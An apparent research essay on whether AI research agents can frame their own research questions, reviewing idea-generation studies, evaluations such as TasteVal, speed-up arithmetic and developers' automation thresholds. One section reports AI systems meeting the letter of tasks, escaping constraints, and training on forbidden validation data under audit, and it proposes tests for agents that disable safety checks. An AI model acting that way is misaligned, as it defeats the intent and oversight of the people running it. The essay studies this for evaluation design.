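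Predictability is the most telling of these weaknesses, because the procedure was supposed to prevent it. In the weather study, much of the result followed from the exact mathematics of a set of 50 forecasts. In the tree-cover study, the correction the agent tested had little to correct, so its lack of effect was not very surprising. The agent had checked its candidate questions for answers that follow from definitions, but it was checking its own work. The critic raised between 21 and 26 points in each run and improved how the agent measured things, but it never changed the agent's choice of question.

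The evidence has other limits besides the small number of runs. All the judges were AI models, and nobody has compared their scores with human decisions on the same papers, though Fujimura plans a human evaluation. The registered plan called for five runs after a pilot, but after seeing the results of three of them, Fujimura amended the plan to count the pilot and cancelled the last run. The change probably did little harm, since Fujimura discloses it and the pilot used the same frozen system, but it did add a run whose result was already known. No run left out the procedure, the critic or the reviewer, so the good and bad features of the questions can't be traced to any one of these components.

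### What happened to the ideas that looked novel

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Some wrote research ideas, and some reviewed ideas without knowing whether a person or a language model had written them.

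People also set the boundaries in a study that compared AI research ideas with human ones. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) notes that all the ideas had to fit one of seven topics on prompting language models, and that a person reordered one group of AI ideas after the automatic ranking. The AI system generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), 79 reviewers gave the AI ideas 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. They rated the AI ideas slightly less feasible, but that difference was not statistically significant.

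The obvious next step was to carry the ideas out, which is expensive and which few people had tried. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers do so. Each chose preferred topics, received an idea from one of them at random, and spent around 100 hours turning it into experiments and a short paper. They could change experimental details such as the data set, but not the proposed method. In all they completed 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones, and 58 reviewers then scored the projects without knowing where the ideas came from. The scores below run from 1 to 10:

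| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost their whole lead because their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures. It is less clear whether they ended up worse. None of the final differences is significant when each idea is counted once. The human ideas come out significantly ahead on everything but novelty if each of the 181 reviews is counted separately, but the first analysis is better because several reviews of one project are not independent evidence.

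Poor execution doesn't seem to explain the drop, since reviewers rated the two groups of projects almost equally for faithfulness to the original idea and for code quality. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* adds that six of the AI projects skipped a planned evaluation by human judges, but that this accounts for only a small part of the drop.

These ideas came from a system that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the scores don't show what current models would achieve. The finding about judges may remain relevant for longer. Experts' scores for an idea correlated only weakly with their scores for the finished project, and the correlation was moderately negative for excitement about the AI ideas. If experts in a field cannot tell from a proposal which ideas will work, a rating of 3.2 or 3.4 from an AI reviewer is weak evidence of a research question's quality, even when the reviewer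 has the finished paper.

Newer agents can also do the experiments. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents used hundreds of hours of processor time on open questions that people had set. They produced some minor findings that interested the researchers who had worked on the questions before, but they didn't substantively answer the questions.

### Judging a question before anyone has answered it

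Simon's first test of a good problem was whether someone would care about the answer. Fujimura mentions a 2026 study, After42 by Fan Nie, Zihao Wang and colleagues, that applies this test literally by examining whether experts in mathematics, statistics, theoretical computer science and physics find an agent's questions interesting. After42 comes closer to testing the choice of question than the study by Si and colleagues, where the ideas were largely methods for topics already given.

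However, experts' interest is also biased toward ideas like their own. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) had scientists rate AI-generated ideas that built on their own papers. The best single predictor of whether they would adopt an idea was how much it resembled their own ideas. Novelty mattered far less than how probable they thought the idea was. A system that learned from such ratings would learn to propose ideas close to those scientists already have.

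Surprise is another possible test, and it doesn't require a panel of experts. AutoDiscovery, a research agent from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), proposes hypotheses about a data set, tests them, and ranks the results by how far they differ from what its model predicted. It uses the same rule as KEKADA but gives surprise a numerical score. Ai2's *Teaching future scientists to interrogate AI tools for scientific discovery* describes a class at the University of Washington in which 25 student teams proposed a data set and a question, and ten projects went ahead.

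One project found signs that the routine tests used to check a battery's health may wear the battery out. So far this is only a correlation, but the question is worth asking, and the students might not have thought of it. Another group gave the agent 24,000 simulated nuclear-reactor configurations and got nothing worth pursuing, and about half of the hypotheses were illogical. When given real reactor measurements, the agent produced about 15 possible leads. The group blamed the simulated data, because the agent judges how surprising a result is by what it expects of the real world. That can't be the whole explanation, because a third group used six million polymer simulations and found an apparent exception to an old rule about electric charge.

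In each project, the students had to decide which surprises mattered. Ai2 warns that a surprising result may be unimportant or may fail further tests. A surprise may also come from an error in the data, as Kepler suspected when he saw Witelo's table.

A third approach is to see what other scientists go on to study. *ShadowMiner v1* (2026) describes a program that generates problems and hypotheses with a language model released in December 2025, then looks for them in papers published later. Hypotheses that the program had labelled as already existing appeared in later papers more often than those it had labelled new. Perhaps the new ones were less attractive. Or, as *ShadowMiner v1* acknowledges, the model that assigned the labels may have had information from some of the later papers, which led it to label matching hypotheses as existing.

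Even with perfect labels, this method would mostly reward a system for asking questions that other people were about to ask. It would have marked Mendel's question about inheritance as a failure for more than thirty years, because few other researchers pursued it in that time.

### Models that know nothing after 1900, 1913 or 1930

Researchers can test a language model on ideas whose value is already known by training it only on text written before those ideas appeared. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested training a model only on text written up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein presented in 1915. Several teams have since built models of this kind. They remain a long way from a breakthrough like Einstein's, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology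 Daily.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900. He gave it observations that the physics of the time could not explain, along with the thought experiment about a lift that helped Einstein towards general relativity. When asked about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once proposed that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. Most of its answers failed, and imitated the language of old physics without connecting the phenomena.

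Hla also trained versions to reason about such conflicts by working out why nineteenth-century physics fails to explain an observation. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the page for one of them, lists the photoelectric effect, the radiation of hot bodies and radioactive decay as examples, and reports a score of 0.58 on his physics test. A physicist in 1900 did not know that the physics of the time had failed. Many results were unexplained, most of them had dull explanations, and Planck and Einstein succeeded partly by taking the right few seriously. Hla chose the observations for his model, so even a perfect score would show only that it can answer a question someone else has found.

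The largest such model in April 2026 was talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They propose to test whether it can come up with later inventions such as the helicopter, photocopying and Alan Turing's theoretical computer, but they report no results. They did test it on writing Python, a programming language that did not exist in 1930. After seeing some example programs, it could write a few very short ones. In the best example they show, it was given code that shifts each letter of a message five places, and it changed a plus sign to a minus to produce code that shifts them back.

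Later knowledge gets into these models easily, through a modern editor's footnote in an old book or a wrong date in a library catalogue. Talkie has learned some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. Levine and colleagues also used current Claude models to train it in conversation, which they admit affects its behaviour. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests for leaks by asking about 2,344 dated historical events. Correct answers about events after the cut-off are a sign of leakage. Failure to answer is evidence against leakage only if the model can recall earlier events, because a model that had learned no history would fail too.

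Failure is also hard to interpret. Most old text reaches a computer through scanning software, and Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on such text learned only 30 percent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple cleaning raised the figure to 70 percent. Talkie is also small by present standards, with 13 billion parameters. If it never proposes the helicopter, the cause may be bad scans or its size, and a current model with no knowledge of the twentieth century might do much better.

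*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that making language models larger would not enable them to come up with new explanations. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that a language model could plausibly deduce the consequences of general relativity from Einstein's assumptions. But Einstein had too little data to find those assumptions by spotting a pattern, and he could not deduce them because they were his starting point. Zahavy concludes that Einstein needed a third process, a leap to a new explanation, and that language models are "structurally incapable" of it. Zahavy thinks they would need models of the physical world to reason from.

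An experiment from July 2026 gives this some support. Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues gave an AI model of orbital motion several imaginary planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. 张 reports that the model produced a different law of gravity for each system, all of them wrong. Mullainathan is less pessimistic about mathematics. He called AI's refutation in May of an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős a real conceptual advance, because the proof introduced some small new abstractions, although it also combined ideas already in the literature. So "structurally incapable" seems too strong, at least for modest leaps. But Erdős had posed the conjecture, and the AI did not have to decide that it mattered.

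A more recent cut-off avoids the bad scans and the small models. *InquiTree* (2026) compared agents' performance on papers from before and after their training cut-offs and found that nearly all the agents did worse on the later papers. Some of what looks like scientific judgement may therefore be memory. But the test pool contained only 30 papers, and the later ones may have been harder.

### Why the same topics keep coming up

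Fujimura's agents kept returning to the same satellite data, and the 12 models that Bisht and colleagues tested gave overlapping hypotheses. Either the models or their instructions could be responsible, and the remedy depends on which. Researchers can rewrite an instruction in a minute, but a tendency that comes from training may affect everyone who uses the model.

*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) has the most data on this. Tang and Yang combined five language models with five prompting methods, including the designs of The AI Scientist and Google's Co-Scientist, and collected 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas. Each idea started from five published papers. They compared the ideas' meanings much as Bisht and colleagues did, but measured distance instead of similarity, so higher values mean greater differences.

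Within a research area, AI ideas were closer together than human papers, with average distances of 0.554 and 0.599. The gap appeared in 11 of 12 fields, all except mathematics. The AI ideas were also closer to the five papers they started from, at a distance of 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of the five.

Their breakdown suggests that instructions and models affect different things. Agent Laboratory, a design whose agents are told to produce something "unlike anything seen before", generated ideas at a distance of 0.382 from the starting point, the closest of any design to the human papers' distance. A single plain request for a novel idea reached only 0.265. But Agent Laboratory's ideas were also the most similar to one another, at 0.541. Telling a model to move further from the starting point seems to work, but the model tends to produce similar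 ideas each time.

Changing the model affected the distance travelled less than changing the design did, with averages from 0.289 to 0.337, but it affected how alike the ideas were at least as much. GPT-5.4, the only model in the group that wasn't a fairly small open one, fell furthest short of human papers on both measures. These results give no sign that stronger models search more broadly, though one model is not enough to show that they search more narrowly.

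Fujimura's development runs suggest the same thing. The instructions moved the candidates from computer science to society, and the choice of model then affected which society they were about. With the hint in place, 14 of Claude's 15 candidates in run 13 used Japanese institutions and data, while none of gpt-6.1-sol's did, although all the instructions were in Japanese.

Training can cause convergence by itself. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* describes a system that ran a model's research ideas as real experiments and rewarded the model for good results. The average idea improved but the best ones did not, because the model converged on safe, simple proposals. This mechanism differs from the one Bisht and colleagues blame, because the reward came from experiments rather than from human raters.

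To separate the causes properly, researchers would have to give several models several different research areas, and also no area, with many runs of each combination. Tang and Yang's grid has the right structure, but people picked the five starting papers every time, so it can't show what a model would do without an assigned area.

### Which people to compare them with

Whether 0.554 is narrow depends on the human figure, and Tang and Yang's comparison somewhat favors people. Their human papers come from many authors with different training and equipment, while the AI ideas come from five models. A single scientist who had to write hundreds of proposals would surely repeat some too. A later paper may also cite one of the five starting papers only in passing, and its distance from them is then weak evidence of how boldly its authors explored.

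Two of their other measures need similar care. AI ideas covered 28.5 percent of the following year's most popular keywords in a field, compared with 36.5 percent for later human papers. But matching next year's popular topics shows an ability to keep up with what other researchers study, which is almost the opposite of finding a neglected question. They also estimated an idea's likely impact from the citations of the 20 most similar human papers, so an idea unlike any existing paper would be scored on papers that have little to do with it.

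*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) tries to make the starting points of humans and models more equal. For each human paper, it reconstructs a few earlier works that probably inspired it. It too finds that the models' ideas cluster around particular kinds of opportunity, while the human ones are more varied. This is a better design, though it still compares models' ideas with published papers that have been through months of work and peer review.

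Si and colleagues compared individual ideas from people and a model on the same topics, which is the right comparison for assigning credit. It may still have underrated the people, because researchers asked to write an idea for a study, on topics someone else chose, may not submit their best one. The fairest version would give several researchers the same two sentences about the area, the same procedure and the same day or so of work as Fujimura's agent, and have reviewers judge every paper without knowing who wrote it. The argument from parity applies here, since nobody should require the agent to be better than most doctoral students at finding a question.

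The repeated use of AlphaEarth may also reflect how the runs were set up, since Fujimura's agent started each one with no memory of the others. A human scientist who forgot everything after each project and then received the same instructions might well choose wetlands twice in a row.

An AI system's effect on science as a whole can't be judged by comparing it with one scientist, because thousands of laboratories may use the same few models. A preference that would be harmless in one researcher could then steer a whole field. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao has a related worry. He fears that if a prompt can settle hard and easy questions alike, people will lose their sense of which questions are difficult and which are worth the effort. The few far-reaching questions would then be harder to pick out, and *Research with AI Agents* assumes that people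 will still have to find them. If Tao is right, people may get worse at finding them while the machines improve, and a human baseline measured in 2026 would be too high for later comparisons.

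## What this means for capability evaluations of research agents

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, and developers and outsiders use it to judge how useful or dangerous the system is. The people who build these evaluations for research agents nearly always choose the research question themselves, because scores are easiest to compare when every agent works on the same question. As a result, most published scores measure what an agent does with a question that someone else chose.

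### What an evaluation fixes in advance

Before the agent starts, the builders of a typical evaluation write the task, supply the data, decide how to score the result and limit the time or computing power. Of the five decisions, they have settled the area, the question and the evaluator, and usually much of the representation. They also decide which output counts. A high score is good evidence that the agent searches well in a space that people have defined, but it is no evidence either way about whether the agent could have defined that space itself.

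METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks before the model's release. One was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible (METR, 2026). An agent may find a trick there that nobody else has thought of, but everyone in the competition already knows what counts as a better answer.

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which expresses an agent's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. So somebody must have defined each task well enough to know when an expert has finished it. It isn't obvious where a scientist's decision about what to study next would fall on this scale.

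### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), the most careful recent attempt to measure research judgement, defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. It tests only the last two, on problems that people have already chosen. *TastyBench*, a 2025 project by Mahajan and colleagues, calls these two skills tactical taste and compares them to choosing how to climb a mountain.

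The benchmark has eight open-ended tasks in AI research. Jaffe and Sherburn keep them secret so that no model can train on them, but they published a similar task that they did not use. In it, the agent gets about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, from 1.47 billion in Mandarin down to 12 million in Zulu, and has to choose 500 million for training a small language model. A fixed program trains the model, and the score is the model's average error in predicting good text, with all nine languages counting equally. The agent might filter out spam or repeat the scarce Zulu pages. In the sample run, the agent's first experiment gives every language an equal share with no filtering, so it uses the Zulu text nearly five times.

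Jaffe and Sherburn split the work between two agents to separate judgement from programming skill. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes each experiment in words. A second agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs it and reports back. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8. A monitoring model checks each description before it reaches the Coder, so that the Researcher can't leave research decisions to the Coder. Each run gets 40 hours of computing time on one H100, a chip widely used for training AI, within a limit of 120 hours of elapsed time.

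Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task. After 4 to 16 paid hours of reading about the subject, the experts worked with the same Coder and limits, and could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. The best expert attempt on each task became the baseline.

The main measure is how much computing a model needs to reach a given score. If the best expert finishes with a certain score after 40 hours and the model first reaches that score after 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The leading models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

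The comparison somewhat disadvantages the model, because its figure averages six runs per task while the experts' figure uses their best attempt. But the best of about three people may be well short of the best that people can do. The interval is wide mainly because results differ greatly from task to task, and Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single model's figure.

The trend is much slower when measured by the quality of the final result, ignoring the computing it took. That quality doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration. Both trends can be right because progress is slow late in a run, so a model that is only slightly better than the expert may reach the expert's final score many hours sooner. Recent models have improved more in how quickly they reach a good answer than in how good their final answer is.

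The experts were still ahead in one respect. The strongest of them began by measuring how much results varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas by having a model classify 540 of the submissions that other models had chosen as their final answers. The categories ranged from adjustments of known recipes to inventions with some part that does not exist in the literature. No submission from the models or the experts was classified as an invention. Of the experts' submissions, 20 percent were adjustments, 72 percent combined known methods and 8 percent modified a known method. A task with a clear score and 40 hours of computing may reward combining known methods, so the absence of inventions is weak evidence that the models lack something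 their human competitors have.

### Newer tests of execution and of judgement

Several tests from the second half of 2026 also keep the question fixed. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script (a program that gives a model extra training) run faster. METR randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because assignment was random, this is good evidence about how much the models help with that kind of task.

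*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents inside OpenAI complete 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They pass 79 percent of checks on training runs but fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks that involve running finished models.

Such figures from real work are far below what benchmarks would suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the length of tasks that agents complete 80 percent of the time. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam says that real work is messier than a benchmark. Incomplete framing is part of that mess, but so are unfamiliar code and colleagues who want different things, so the ratios don't measure the value of good framing.

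A few tests come closer to the choice of question, and the models do worse on them:

- For TASTE, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, collected 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers discussed their disagreements before settling on which proposal in each pair was better. Fable 5 agreed with them 60 percent of the time, against an estimated 77 percent for another human researcher and 50 percent for a coin.
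- Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.
- In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's evidence on public models. One task was to design a new AI evaluation. As Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports, METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful.

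These results are suggestive, but each has a weakness. TASTE has only 92 pairs, so a score of 60 percent is barely distinguishable from guessing. It also measures agreement with experts' preferences, and Si and colleagues found that experts' scores for an idea predict its success poorly. METR's zero would be more informative if we knew how often human researchers succeed at the same assignment, since most first attempts at an evaluation are probably not much use.

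Training may explain some of the gap. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so developers can reward models for correct ones. Nobody has an equally quick way to check whether a question is good. If that is the cause, the weakness could shrink as soon as developers find a usable substitute for such a check, and an evaluation from 2026 would be a poor guide to how long the weakness will last.

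### Crediting the agent with framing that people did

When introducing their own test, Hall and Myers say that broader analyses of experimental taste show AI's ability "to self-direct research" has doubled every three months and now exceeds that of experts. That overstates what TasteVal measured, because Jaffe and Sherburn wrote every question themselves and list the choice of problem among the things they did not measure. For example, when a Researcher directs a series of experiments on multilingual training data, someone else has already chosen that subject.

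The same error can enter a forecast without anyone stating it. Jaffe and Sherburn put their doubling rate into a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The probability of a runaway driven by improvements in research taste alone rose from 51 to 88 percent, and the median date for superhuman AI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. To get these figures, they had to assume that the ability to choose problems improves as fast as the ability to choose experiments. They state this assumption and add that the results are upper bounds if it fails, but someone who repeats only the 88 percent leaves this out.

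### Treating missing framing as a safety margin

The evidence that agents choose questions badly doesn't mean they must learn to choose well before they can speed up AI research dramatically or do much harm with their research skills, because people can give them the questions. Most of what METR asked of its participants amounts to "make this script run faster." OpenAI's agents likewise worked on the Navier–Stokes question, which mathematicians had already posed.

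Some arithmetic shows how much protection the human share gives. Suppose that framing takes a share f of the time in a research project, that people go on doing it at their old speed, and that agents do the rest s times faster. The project as a whole speeds up by:

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

In a 100-day project with f = 0.1 and s = 100, people spend 10 days on framing, and the other 90 days of work shrink to 0.9 days. The total is 10.9 days, so the project goes 9.2 times faster. If framing takes 30 days instead, the total is 30.7 days, and the project goes 3.3 times faster.

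| Share of time spent on framing | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 10 percent | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 30 percent | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

These are illustrations, since nobody has a reliable value for f. The formula, known as Amdahl's law, limits the speed-up to 1/f, so the need for human framing is a real limit, though a high one. With s = 100, the whole project would still go about twice as fast if framing took up about half of people's research time.

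Some questions take more than a sentence to frame. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that designing and implementing each TasteVal task took about 30 hours. Much of that time went into precautions that ordinary research doesn't need, such as trying to break the scoring, but a good evaluator can take a long time to build in a laboratory too. Even then, the person who does this work already wants the answer and can reuse the framing. If ten similar 90-day projects share one 10-day framing, agents that do the projects 100 times faster cut the total from 910 days to 19.

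Consistent with this, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, but OpenAI thinks agents are meaningfully accelerating its research.

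### What the formula leaves out

Experiments take computing, and a faster agent doesn't make the chips faster. Suppose that of the 100 days, 10 go on framing, 30 on waiting for experiments and 60 on everything else. Agents that do the 60 days' work 100 times faster would cut the total to 40.6 days, a speed-up of only 2.5. The skill that TasteVal measures could shorten the wait for experiments. If the multiplier of 2.3 carried over to this project, the wait would fall from 30 days to 13 and the overall speed-up would rise to 4.2. An agent can therefore remove much of a bottleneck without choosing a question.

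The share f also changes once the rest of the work speeds up. In the first example, framing went from 10 percent of the project to 92 percent. In *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, 龙 reports that OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate may take up more of its researchers' time and become the new bottleneck. People might respond by framing more carelessly, or by letting agents suggest questions and choosing among them. People also return to framing in the middle of a project, as Maxwell did, and faster results would make them do so more often. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, covers where the company's researchers spend their time, and regular figures of that kind would show whether f is rising or falling.

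The formula also counts every finished project equally, whether its answer is trivial or important. A laboratory that runs out of good questions could therefore finish projects nine times faster and learn little more. Researchers also tend to use up a field's easy ideas first.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works in the other direction, from overall progress back to the researchers. Cotra starts from METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before. The steps are roughly these:

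1. Better methods are only one source of capability, and the computing used for training is another. To double overall progress, methods have to improve about two to three times as fast.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, the labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Each new improvement is harder to find than the last, so keeping up the pace takes still more, perhaps ten times in all.

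Cotra calls the tenfold estimate very uncertain, though Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelvefold. If the tenfold estimate is right, the formula implies that the work agents have not sped up used to take no more than a tenth of researchers' time, which would leave little room for slow human framing. But the estimate comes from a simple model of how research works, and staff have often misjudged their own productivity, so their similar figure is only mild support.

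### How developers word their thresholds

AI companies publish policies that list which AI capabilities would lead them to take stronger precautions, and AI research is one of them. In Cotra's paraphrase of Anthropic's July 2026 policy, the threshold for AI research has two conditions. Overall capabilities must be advancing, or about to advance, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. The cause must also plausibly be AI automating research, rather than more computing power or other inputs. Neither condition depends on who sets the aims, so Anthropic could cross the threshold even if people chose every research question.

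Anthropic may already have crossed the threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found, in AP's (2026) summary, that development was about twice as fast as a year earlier. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times, with AI probably responsible for most of the increase. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, reads its finding as showing that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. The company had told investors that it "may imminently meet" it. Outsiders will find the case hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

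The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI that improves itself. A model reaches the lower level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, whose aims are set by someone else. The upper level is fully automated AI research, shown by either a superhuman research-scientist agent or several months in which a generation of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. A superhuman research scientist would presumably choose good questions, but the speed criterion doesn't require that.

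The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework also has one level for acceleration and one for automation. A model reaches the first if people have used it to speed up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates. It reaches the second if it could fully automate the work of any Google team that tries to improve AI, at a similar cost. "Any team" seems to include teams that choose their own topics, so of all these levels, this one comes closest to depending on problem formulation. None of the levels requires an agent to set aims that nobody gave it.

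Thresholds about speed avoid the second error because they measure the combined effect of people and machines. They also make benchmark scores less useful, since a score on a fixed task can't show how fast a company's research is progressing. METR notes that its tests of Opus 5.5 were not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Outsiders need regular data from inside the companies, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

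### A fixed task leaves the means open

An agent may behave in ways that the person who set its aim did not intend. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases, most of them first-hand accounts, in which AI systems surprised the researchers who built or used them. Some systems met the letter of a task without doing what people wanted, and others broke out of constraints that their developers had thought secure. EURISKO had done both in the early 1980s. None of these systems needed a goal of its own to behave this way, because an unexpected route to the assigned goal was enough.

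To prevent such behaviour in TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn blocked the Researcher from running experiments itself, hid the test data, and had another model audit every run, with people confirming what it flagged. A third of the invalid submissions involved training on the validation data, which every task forbids. The auditor flagged none of the final submissions from the current leading models. Jaffe and Sherburn attribute the low rates partly to how carefully they designed the prompts and the environment, so the same models might behave worse with looser instructions.

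An evaluation that aims to measure risk therefore needs a separate score for the methods an agent uses. A team could give an agent a harmless goal, such as reducing a script's running time, in a setting where the quickest way to achieve it is to take computing power from other people's jobs or switch off a safety check. The agent could then score well on the task but very badly on its methods.

### Designs that would separate the abilities

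Evaluators can find out how much an agent depends on human framing by giving it less. The example task about nine languages could come in four versions:

| Framing supplied | What the agent would be told |
|---|---|
| Everything | Choose 500 million tokens from this pool to get the lowest error on this test |
| No evaluator | Choose 500 million tokens so that the model handles good text in all nine languages |
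| No evaluator or fixed form of answer | Improve a small language model in these nine languages |
| Area only | Find out something worth knowing about training data for multilingual models |

A drop in performance from one row to the next would show how much the missing piece contributed. The last version has no common score, so experts would have to judge the results without knowing whether a person or a machine produced them. Human researchers would also need to attempt all four versions, because people probably do worse too when nobody tells them how to recognise an answer.

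Jaffe and Sherburn have tried the second version on four of their tasks. When the models had no access to the scoring or the validation data, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and that of Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. Both models usually responded by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public data that resembled its guess at the hidden test, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, which often predicted the real score badly. Building a substitute evaluator is part of formulating the problem, and the newer model did it better here. However, neither drop is statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts could see the score while they worked, so it isn't clear that losing access hurt the models' results more than it would hurt people's.

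An evaluation could separately test how well agents choose research questions and how well they answer them. People and agents would each propose questions in the same area, and the organisers would randomly assign each question to a person or an agent. If agents' questions led to poor results whoever worked on them, the problem would be the questions. If they led to poor results only when agents worked on them, the problem would be the execution. Si and colleagues did half of this when they had researchers carry out ideas from both sources.

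Whatever the design, the organisers should report every run. If an agent has a 10 percent chance of producing a good paper, a team that runs it 20 times has an 88 percent chance of getting at least one, and readers who see only that paper will greatly overestimate the agent. Fujimura's study avoids this problem, as does TasteVal's average over six runs per task.

Results should come with the kind of record that King proposes, which gives the time of each human intervention and the decision it settled. Counting words or tokens would be misleading, because a decision such as whether to stop takes few words whether a person or an agent makes it. 龙 reports that deciding what to do, and whether to continue or stop, makes up a very small part of the text that OpenAI's agents produce. That is some evidence that people make most of those decisions. A better way to measure how much an intervention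 mattered is to restart the agent from the same point without it and compare the outcomes.

Most of the cost of such experiments is for human experts. With eight tasks in all four versions, six agent runs on each version of each task would cost about $54,000 at TasteVal's prices. Two experts for each version of each task would cost about $584,000, and it would be hard to find 64 suitable people who had not already seen the tasks.
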